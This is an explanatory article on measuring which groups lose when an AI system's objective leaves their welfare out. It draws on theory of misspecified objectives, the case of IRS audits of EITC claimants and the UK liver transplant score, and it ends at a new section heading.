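# Measuring who bears the costs when deployed AI objectives omit a group

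## What it means for an AI objective to leave a group out

Hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to rank patients, screen job applicants and decide whom to help first. Each system has an objective, the quantity its developers build or train it to maximise or predict. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the general task as finding, from a set X of feasible options, the option x that gives the best value of the objective, a function f(x). An effect that enters neither f nor the limits on X has no influence on which option is chosen, however much it matters to the people who experience it.

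A predictive system's objective depends on a label, the recorded variable that developers train the model to predict. Hospitals have no record of how sick each patient will be next year, so one widely used American health score predicted next year's medical costs instead. Cost is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. A model cannot distinguish a proxy from the goal it stands in for. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds proxies at every stage of development. The task stands in for a real-world problem, the objective for a goal, and the test data for the world.

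An AI objective omits a group when it leaves out some or all of the group's welfare. For example, a patient can be in the data and receive a score but still lose out because the score counts only part of what treatment would do for them. An omitted group is not necessarily worse off. Economists call effects on outsiders externalities, a term Nokhiz and colleagues use for benefits as well as costs.

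### Four forms of omission

Sometimes the system predicts a poor substitute for the outcome that matters. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the stated aim is to reduce crime but the models learn from arrests. Arrests track where police have been more closely than where crime occurs, so the models keep rating heavily patrolled neighbourhoods as dangerous.

Sometimes an objective measures the right outcome but counts only part of a group's benefit. The score that ranks patients in the UK for donor livers counts survival only over the first five years after a transplant, so it leaves out the most benefit for patients who could live for decades.

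A group can also be missing from the data. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) reports that the mobile game Pokémon Go placed fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of imbalances in the data behind its maps. The company tried to fix this and found it hard.

Finally, the people affected may be neither users nor customers. The navigation app Waze sends drivers down streets unsuited to heavy traffic, and Overdorf and colleagues note that residents who do not use the app have no explicit way to give it feedback. Some residents responded by reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their streets so that the app would send drivers elsewhere.

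LaCroix expects the most consequential failures in cases like this last one. He divides the people around a system into "shareholders", who build, run, use or profit from it, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. The two groups often overlap, but where they do not, the people harmed by the objective cannot change it.

### Why objectives are incomplete

The formal study of such gaps borrows from contract economics. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody writes such contracts, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some of what matters, and the parties may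 prefer to leave a gap and renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that each reason has a counterpart in AI design, and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They compare a robot's reward function with a human's contract, using the example of a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it, because law, custom and the fear of a bad reputation fill the gap. The robot lacks these constraints unless someone builds them in. Their definition of misalignment also covers more people than the customer. It compares the reward function with the welfare of "relevant humans", who include the designer, the user and others affected by the system's behaviour.

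One result from this literature applies directly to omitted groups. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured parts pull effort away from the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite teachers as an example. Tying teachers' pay to test scores shifts their effort from creative problem-solving to test preparation, so a flat salary may serve pupils better.

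Overdorf and colleagues object to treating every omission as an accident of this sort. A firm may know what its objective leaves out and have no incentive to include it. Their example is Uber, which they say matches riders with drivers to maximise profit while minimising drivers' wages. Making that matching fair between groups of drivers would spread the low pay evenly. Whether the omission was deliberate affects blame and the likely remedy, but not the size of the drivers' loss.

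### A model of the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalized the contracting idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes, all valued by one person, the principal, whose utility U increases with each attribute. The attributes share a resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s. Because C also increases with every attribute, raising one leaves less of the resource for the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The principal gives the system an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L.

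Theorem 1 applies to any continuous objective that increases with each of the J attributes it includes. If optimisation converges to a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled at its best state while some attribute the objective omits is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would leave the objective unchanged but free some of the shared resource. Using that resource to raise an attribute the objective does count would then increase the objective, so the system could not have been at its best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "is not surprising, and may not even be suboptimal", since an attribute at its floor is bad only if the attribute was worth something.

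"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The designers' objective includes only the first two. As the system optimizes that objective, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

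The same arithmetic can describe people if the four numbers are the welfare of four groups, A to D, each starting at 2 and unable to fall below zero.

| What the objective counts | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| All four groups | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A and B only | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| A and B only, with C and D held at 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 2 | 2 | 17.56 |

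When the objective leaves out C and D, A and B together gain 4.14 and C and D together lose 10, compared with an objective that counts everyone.

This reading applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but they do not propose it themselves. Their model has a single principal, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Neth (2026) comes closer in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth says that an attribute may stand for one person's well-being, and also pictures attributes as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, with some parties absent from the bargaining. Reading the model this way requires that welfare be comparable between people, a problem that Neth openly assumes away.

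The last row of the table matters for measurement because A and B can each rise from 2 to 6.78 without taking anything from C and D, by using slack in the shared resource. The final step from 6.78 to 7.07 gives A and B another 0.58 in total and takes everything C and D have. So the theorem describes where optimisation ends, and a system that stops before that point may have done an omitted group little or no damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the unmentioned attributes constant as one remedy. Neth replies that designers leave attributes out largely because they cannot measure them, which also makes those attributes hard to hold constant.

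Totals can mislead here too. Neth defines loss in two ways, relative to the best feasible state and relative to the state before optimisation began. In the example, the first loss is 5.86, but the second is negative because the total rises from 8 to 14.14. An evaluator who reported only the second loss would report an improvement, even though C and D fell from 2 to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, that total utility eventually falls below any given level. It holds only if the minimum value of some attribute the objective omits is low enough, and Neth points out that its main condition rules out every utility function with a lower bound. Theorem 1 needs neither assumption and is more useful for determining who is made worse off.

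Theorem 1 requires the groups to compete, so that taking something from C frees something A can use. This is usually the case with hospital beds, staff hours or a fixed budget. The requirement fails when the groups' interests coincide, and an omitted group can then gain. For example, a vaccination programme designed only around insured patients also protects their uninsured neighbours, and removing that protection would help nobody. It is also not always obvious in advance which group will end up worse off. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) models drivers with and without routing apps. Depending on the street network and the share of drivers using an app, app users either save time at the others' expense or crowd onto the same routes and have slower journeys than the others.

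An objective that counts every group can still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that at least one such objective will drive the world to the worst point on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In the example above, an objective that counts all four groups but gives A ten times the weight of each of the others leaves A at 9.85 and the others at 0.99 each. The total is about 12.8, lower than when the objective ignored C and D. Cross and colleagues note that their proof shows that such objectives exist, not how often training produces them.

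### Treatment, outcome and loss

People arguing about omitted groups often confuse three findings. A difference in treatment means the system responds differently to people who are alike except for their group. A difference in outcome means the groups end up in different positions, for whatever reason. A loss caused by the system means a group is worse off than it would have been under a stated alternative.

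A difference in outcome, a loss and different treatment can each occur without the others. One group of patients may die sooner than another because its members were sicker before any software processed their files, which is only a difference in outcome. Residents beside a Waze route can suffer a loss even though the app treats all its users alike and makes no decision about the residents, so there is no treatment to compare. Different treatment need not cause a loss. If the objective in the four-group example gives A double weight, A rises from 2 to 7.56 and the others rise from 2 to 3.78. Every group gains relative to the starting point, though B, C and D get less than the 5 they would get from equal weights.

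Common terms for AI harms blur the difference between how much worse a group fares than others and how much it loses. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they describe into five types. Two of these concern gaps between groups. Allocative harms occur when a system withholds resources or opportunities from marginalised groups, and quality-of-service harms occur when it works less well for some people than for others. In both cases, the size of the gap does not measure how much the worse-off group loses. For example, speech recognition that mishears one accent twice as often as another may still save speakers of both accents some typing.

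Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the causal notion of harm precisely. Harm is how much better off a person would have been had the system taken a default action instead, or zero if they would have been no better off. Benefit is likewise how much worse off they would have been, or zero if no worse off. Averaged over the possible outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the ordinary average effect.

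Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Recovery is 80 per cent under both, but treatment 1 harms no one, whereas 10 per cent of patients given treatment 2 die when they would have lived untreated. A group's average gain can hide losses among its members in the same way, and outcome statistics alone will not reveal them. A trial of treatment 2 would show recovery rising from 50 to 80 per cent, but not which of the dead would have survived untreated.

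## Choosing the outcome, the groups and the comparison

Before analysing any data, an evaluator has to decide which outcome to measure, which groups to examine and what to compare the system with. Each choice can change which groups appear worse off, and an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the options that give the most convenient answer.

US tax audits show how much these choices matter. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audits about one return in 190 and chooses many of them with automated risk scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate from 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race or use it to select returns. Most of the gap arose among people claiming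 the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

### An outcome other than the label

The main IRS programme for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax. An evaluator who judged the programme by that aim would check whether the returns it selects contain errors, and most of them probably do.

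The details of the IRS model are confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues built their own models, one to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. The IRS normally learns about errors only on returns it has audited, a problem known as selective labels, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns. They selected the 1.45 per cent of EITC returns that each model ranked highest, matching the share the IRS audited. Some tax was underreported on 89 per cent of the returns selected using the credit model and 90 per cent of those selected using the total-tax model.

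The two models are almost equally good by that test, but they select very different people for audit. The credit model would select 2.84 per cent of Black claimants and 1.09 per cent of others. The total-tax model would select 0.45 per cent of Black claimants and 1.71 per cent of others.

Testing a model against its label assumes that the label defines success correctly. The American health score that predicts medical costs could predict every patient's costs perfectly and still rank a very sick patient who gets little care below a healthier one who gets a lot. Improving the score's accuracy would make it rank patients more closely by cost rather than by need.

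The evaluator needs an outcome that matters to the people affected. About two-thirds of EITC audits happen before the IRS pays the refund, which it holds until the audit ends. Claimants who don't reply typically lose the credit, though some were entitled to it. Elzayn and colleagues mostly measure audit rates, which are a rough guide to these losses because they count a letter asking for one document the same as a long in-person examination. Weeks of delay and credits wrongly lost would be closer to what families experience, but harder to measure.

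*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) explains why money paid or hours of service delivered can be misleading outcomes, though they are tempting to use because agencies often have good records of them. The philosopher John Rawls judged the fairness of a society by how it distributes resources, among which he included rights and opportunities. Amartya Sen and others objected that people need different amounts of a resource to do the same things. For example, evaluators might find that disabled and non-disabled clients receive equal hours of home care, but miss that the disabled clients still can't leave the house.

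### The baseline

For an outcome Y, the effect of a system on a group g is:

effect on g = (average Y in g under the system) − (average Y in g under the baseline)

Both averages are for the same group. Nobody can observe the same people under the system and the baseline at once, so at least one average is an estimate.

The baseline might be no tool, the human decisions that preceded the tool, or a feasible system with a different objective. Suppose caseworkers used to approve 30 per cent of a group's eligible applicants, a new tool approves 40 per cent, and a tool the agency could have built with a better label would approve 50 per cent. The group's approval rate is now 10 percentage points higher than it was under the caseworkers, but 10 points lower than it would be with the better label.

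The table applies the formula to EITC audits. In 2014 the IRS audited an estimated 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of other claimants. Rates are in per cent and effects in percentage points, and a positive effect means more audits.

| Baseline | Black claimants: rate | Black claimants: effect | Other claimants: rate | Other claimants: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | +3.00 | 0 | +1.04 |
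| The same number of audits, at random | 1.45 | +1.55 | 1.45 | −0.41 |
| Perfect detection of overclaimed credits | 2.31 | +0.69 | 1.23 | −0.19 |
| Model predicting all underreported tax | 0.45 | +2.55 | 1.71 | −0.67 |

Compared with no audits, both groups lose. Under the other three baselines, Black claimants lose and other claimants gain, but the Black claimants' loss varies almost fourfold. Whether that loss outweighs the others' gain depends on welfare weights, which set how much a unit of gain or loss to each group counts.

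Perfect detection of overclaimed credits keeps the IRS's objective but removes its prediction errors, so a better model could remove roughly 0.69 points of the burden. The total-tax model changes the objective, and its effect of 2.55 points comes to about 150,000 extra audits of Black claimants across some 28 million EITC returns. The credit model's rates, 2.84 and 1.09 per cent, are close to the IRS's actual rates. This similarity is good evidence, but not proof, that the objective accounts for much of the gap, because the IRS uses several programmes to select returns.

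The objective matters because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different errors. Large overclaims usually involve a child who fails the tests of residence or relationship. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns contain an error of this kind, against 16 per cent of others'. They suggest that one cause is a rule that stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support. The size of the credit limits how much anyone can overclaim, but not how much business income they can hide. A model that targets total underreported tax therefore concentrates on business owners who hide enough income to appear eligible for the credit, and these owners are disproportionately not Black.

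The total-tax model may not be a feasible baseline. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Changing the objective would raise the share of these business returns from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits and make the programme nearly ten times as expensive. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would still need the staff. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the agency has since lost thousands of auditors and other employees, so an alternative that was realistic in 2014 may not be now. In a simulation that held business audits to their existing share, the total-tax model picked more Black claimants than it does in the table, but the gap stayed smaller than the actual one.

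The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The division that handles most EITC audits opened 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the agency's inspector general. The division also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two more. If cuts like these halve every group's audit rate, the gap in percentage points halves too, but the ratio between the groups does not change. TIGTA criticised the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, which left the agency unable to judge whether its changes had worked.

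Analysts also choose a comparison when they adjust for ways in which groups differ, such as income or health, before reporting a gap, as they often do. Kaufman, in *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, says that to adjust for a factor is to "excuse" it. In the tax case, comparing EITC claimants only with each other would excuse the IRS's practice of auditing claimants at more than four times the rate of everyone else. Because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, that practice accounts for about a fifth of the overall racial gap.

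### The cut-off actually in use

A system that ranks people affects them through its cut-off. It changes the decision only for people whom it would select and the baseline would reject, or the reverse. Average scores, or selection rates at a different cut-off, can therefore mislead about who loses.

Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow normal curves of equal spread, and B's mean is 0.3 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that selects the top half of A selects 38 per cent of B, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the cut-off selects only the top 3 per cent of A, the ratio falls to 0.49. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a noisier score that shrinks the gap between the means to 0.15 standard deviations.

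| Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Ratio | Share of B, noisier score | Ratio, noisier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 44% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 7.6% | 0.76 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.49 | 2.1% | 0.70 |

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive the general rule. Let t be the cut-off, Δ the gap between the groups' true means, and ρ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how closely the score tracks the true value. Far out in the tail, the share of a group above the cut-off is roughly the height of its normal curve at t divided by the distance from its mean to t. Dividing A's share by B's cancels the terms in t² and leaves a ratio that grows in proportion to exp(t·ρ·Δ). The cut-off t rises when places are scarcer, and ρ rises when the score is more accurate. Because t and ρ are multiplied in the exponent, a gain in accuracy widens the ratio more when places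 are scarce.

Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in data on about 135,000 American breast cancer patients. The average predicted risk of dying from the cancer within five years was 42 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients. A cut-off that selected the 5 per cent of all patients with the highest predicted risk included 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients. If selection brings faster treatment, this disparity favours the group at higher risk. They say their result does not establish whether a disparity does harm.

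The claim about accuracy has weaker support than the claim about scarcity. Moon and colleagues varied accuracy by adding random noise to finished scores, which makes any ranking more like a lottery. A real improvement to a model could also change the gap between the groups, for instance by replacing a label that understates one group's need. Moon and colleagues advise reporting the ratio over a range of plausible cut-offs, so that an agency can see the effect of a budget cut.

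They prefer ratios because differences look small whenever few people are selected. But the difference gives the number of people affected, so an evaluator should report both. In the example above, B's shortfall is 118 people per thousand when half of A is selected. At the 3 per cent cut-off, the ratio is worse but the shortfall is only 15 per thousand.

Real scores may not follow normal curves, in which case even the direction of the gap can depend on the cut-off. Black EITC claimants tend to underreport more tax than other claimants over most of the range. Yet only 0.05 per cent of them are in the top 1 per cent of cases for hidden business income, compared with 0.21 per cent of other claimants. When the IRS audits fewer than 1.5 per cent of returns, these extreme cases matter more than the average.

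### When nobody has recorded group membership

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, and US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants about it except for mortgages. Analysts often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and updates that estimate using the person's address. Suppose 30 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood. For a person with that surname who lives in that neighbourhood, the odds of being Black rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues used a version that adds first names.

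Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, compared this version with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, giving each voter the most probable label. Nearly a third of Black voters were labeled "white", and about a quarter of those labeled "Black" were not Black.

Errors like these usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose an agency audits 3 per cent of Black people and 1 per cent of everyone else. With the North Carolina error rates, and errors unrelated to who gets audited, the measured audit rate would be 2.5 per cent for people labelled Black and 1.2 per cent for everyone else, a gap of 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.

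However, the errors are often related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues also studied car insurance premiums, which averaged $2.66 a month more for Black voters than for white voters. Blurring alone would have cut the measured gap to $1.71, but using inferred race increased it to $3.42. The method tends to label people as Black if they live in areas with many Black residents, and premiums there are higher whatever the driver's race. This is an extreme case, because the premiums were averages for each postcode, age group and gender. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) found that results can also depend on how sure an analyst wants to be before assigning a label.

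Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black instead of a racial label, and calculated two estimates that err in opposite directions. Let b be that probability, and let Y be 1 if the IRS audited the taxpayer and 0 if not.

- The weighted estimate computes the Black audit rate by giving each taxpayer a weight of b, computes the other rate with weights of 1 − b, and subtracts. It is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same b. This could happen because names and addresses don't fully capture differences in marriage rates, and unmarried claimants may face more audits.
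- The regression estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to Y against b. It is too high if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher b face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes.

If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues tested the conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records. Both held in the matched data, for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. Nationally, the estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, which correspond to the ratios of 2.9 and 4.7. The audit rates in the baseline table come from the weighted estimate, so they probably understate the gaps.

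Without such conditions, the range of possible disparities can be too wide to be useful. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that proxies alone generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, and recommends reporting every value consistent with the data. For tax audits, Elzayn and colleagues report that this range includes both higher and lower audit rates for Black taxpayers. The narrower range obtained with the conditions is therefore only as credible as the check against voter records. Elzayn and colleagues repeated that check in six other states and got similar results.

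### Small groups and many comparisons

The average for a broad group can hide losses in a subgroup. The tax study compares Black taxpayers with everyone else, and counts people who report Hispanic ethnicity or more than one race as non-Black. Its main result therefore cannot show whether the IRS also audits Hispanic taxpayers unusually often. When Elzayn and colleagues divided EITC claimants further, they found a racial gap in audit rates of more than 4 percentage points among unmarried men with dependents, about twice the gap among all claimants.

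Finer categories need more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in a selection rate from 10 to 8 per cent takes about 3,200 people in each group. If the smaller group makes up 2 per cent of applicants, the evaluator needs records on 160,000 applicants. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 per cent takes about 13,500 people per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. A larger comparison group reduces the number needed from the smaller group, but detecting the fall to 8 per cent still takes over 1,400 members of the smaller group, however large the comparison group is.

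Moon and colleagues had this problem in their work with a Toronto child welfare agency. They had data on 583 families, so a 5 per cent cut-off selected only about 29. The system selected 9.1 per cent of inner-city families and 3.2 per cent of outer-city families, a ratio of 2.8. These rates imply about 16 inner-city and 13 outer-city families, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.4 to 5.8.

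Testing many subgroups creates the opposite risk, of finding losses that aren't there. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 subgroups. If the system affected none of them, 40 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would still have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one false finding. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.125 per cent. This roughly doubles the sample each subgroup needs, which is hardest to achieve for small groups. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, so it suits a first search for subgroups to study further.

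The largest gap found in a search tends to be an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest, and neither correction fixes this. The evaluator should confirm the gap on new data before stating the size of the loss. A small subgroup with no significant gap may still be losing a lot, for example if the estimated effect is zero but the confidence interval runs from a 6-point loss to a 6-point gain.

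## Testing a published formula with constructed cases

If an agency publishes its formula, an evaluator can look for disfavoured groups without records of real people. The evaluator identifies the formula's inputs, invents two people who differ in one respect, and compares their scores. Varying the other inputs then shows whether some people can never score high enough to be selected.

### The UK liver score

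Since March 2018 the UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adult on the national waiting list is offered a donated liver first. It replaced a system of regional zones in which hospitals gave priority to the patients with the most severe disease. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* defines the score as a patient's predicted five-year survival with the liver on offer, minus their predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

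Let T₁ be the number of years a patient would live with the transplant and T₀ the number without it. Then, with E standing for the average over possible outcomes:

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)]

The important part is "min", which counts any survival longer than five years as exactly five. Take two invented patients whose survival is known for certain:

| | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Full gain | Gain the score counts |
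|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 3 | 38 | 35 | 2 |
| 62-year-old | 1 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

The five-year limit cuts the younger patient's benefit from 35 years to 2 and the older patient's from 15 to 4, so the older patient gets the liver. A better operation would not raise the 30-year-old's score, because their survival with a transplant already counts as the maximum of five years. Anyone who would live x of the next five years without a transplant can score at most 5 − x, so the 30-year-old can overtake the 62-year-old only by becoming ill enough to die within a year without one. Years of life beyond the fifth are an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense.

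The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group objected in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years". Reading the list of the score's 28 inputs would not reveal this problem. The researchers add that public descriptions of the score list its inputs prominently, although the outcome it predicts often matters more for fairness.

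### Running the score

An evaluator can run a formula without being able to follow it. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, built a public web calculator for the score with his team. Health service staff had repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, that she wouldn't understand the score, but she used the calculator to find out how much her age counted against her.

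Running the score also exposed an odd result about cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, criticised the score. As Narayanan and colleagues explain the problem, the score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

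The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, so no single coefficient showed the effect of having cancer. The effect appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were healthier in other ways. The original data are consistent with this, as NHS Blood and Transplant recorded 4 per cent of the cancer patients as hospital inpatients, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

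In 2024 Attia and colleagues published a modelling study on age. They began with 2,093 patients who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit since 2002 and kept the 1,808 who had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. They combined each patient's age and blood results with synthetic data representative of such patients, then calculated the survival predictions behind the score. They measured severity with UKELD, a separate score based mainly on blood tests. A patient normally needs a UKELD score of at least 49 to join the list, and a score above 60 indicates highly urgent disease.

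| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score, in days | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill, yet the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients could expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the minimum for transplantation, while many younger patients needed a severity score above 60 to expect one. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, made a slightly more absolute claim to the *Financial Times*, saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. Attia and colleagues also ran the American and Eurotransplant severity scores for comparison and found that they did not favour either age group.

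The gap in scores comes mostly from predicted survival without a transplant, where the groups' medians differ by 598 days. Their medians with a transplant differ by only 26 days. If the typical younger patient had the older group's 263 days without a transplant, their score would be 1,310, almost the same as the older group's. The five-year limit is only part of the explanation, because the model also predicts that younger patients live about three times as long on the waiting list as older patients who are just as ill.

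The five-year limit (about 1,826 days) then prevents younger patients from making up the difference. Even if a transplant were certain to keep the typical younger patient alive for the full five years, that patient would score only 965, while three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116.

Constructed cases cannot show whether the waiting-list prediction is right. Attia and colleagues doubt the prediction because the waiting-list data are biased and have limited follow-up. Hospitals used to transplant the sickest patients first, which removed them from the data when they were most likely to die. The developers gave extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but few people wait longer than two years, so there was little data to check the later predictions against.

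### The defence and the revisions

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, first simulated ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival with one, and by the difference between the two. They judged the difference best on waiting-list deaths and years of life. Defenders of the scheme can point to its first two years, when deaths on the waiting list fell (p<0.0001) and survival from listing rose (p=0.005), while survival after transplantation did not get worse. Attia and colleagues (2024) also note that death rates evened out across age groups as livers moved from younger to older patients. Part of the shift may therefore have corrected an earlier disadvantage for older people.

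It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the score, because the UK switched from regional to national sharing at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by reaching very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers. The longer-term results are also less impressive. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, before the scheme 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of being listed. In the yearly groups since, which include the pandemic, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent.

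Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) answered the criticism in *The Lancet* with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Prasad and colleagues argue that younger people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Recurrence is a good reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but it does not explain why a patient with cancer should be predicted to survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient who doesn't have cancer.

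A better reason for caution about the age criticism comes from *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which compares patients who did and did not receive transplants over a much longer period than five years. It puts the average gain at 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for older patients. These averages also stop at a time limit, so they undercount the youngest patients' gain, and the people who received transplants may have differed from those who didn't. But they suggest that a longer horizon would put patients in their thirties and forties roughly level with those in their fifties and sixties, rather than far ahead as in the invented example.

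NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs the scheme, updated the models in October 2022 after concern that cancer patients were getting few offers. Its statisticians had run 14 simulations of who would have received livers in 2018–19. The agency lists the main results they compared as deaths and removals by type of liver disease, how often a cancer patient came first, and total years of life. None of these was broken down by age, and the update kept the five-year limit.

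In April 2025, patient groups were still asking for a longer horizon in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to a formal review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its September statement on the draft review, *NLOS*, endorses recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, score patients on a broader measure of need, provide a score calculator and introduce appeals. The charity also complains that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

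NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* shows that in November 2025 the agency's statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, would help lead its implementation.

A patient with a low score may still get a transplant, because the score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have stopped functioning. Transplant centres choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and those livers made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. PSC Support calls this route a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages. Attia and colleagues' modelled scores therefore do not show how many younger people waited longer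 or died because of the formula.

### Overbooked clinic appointments

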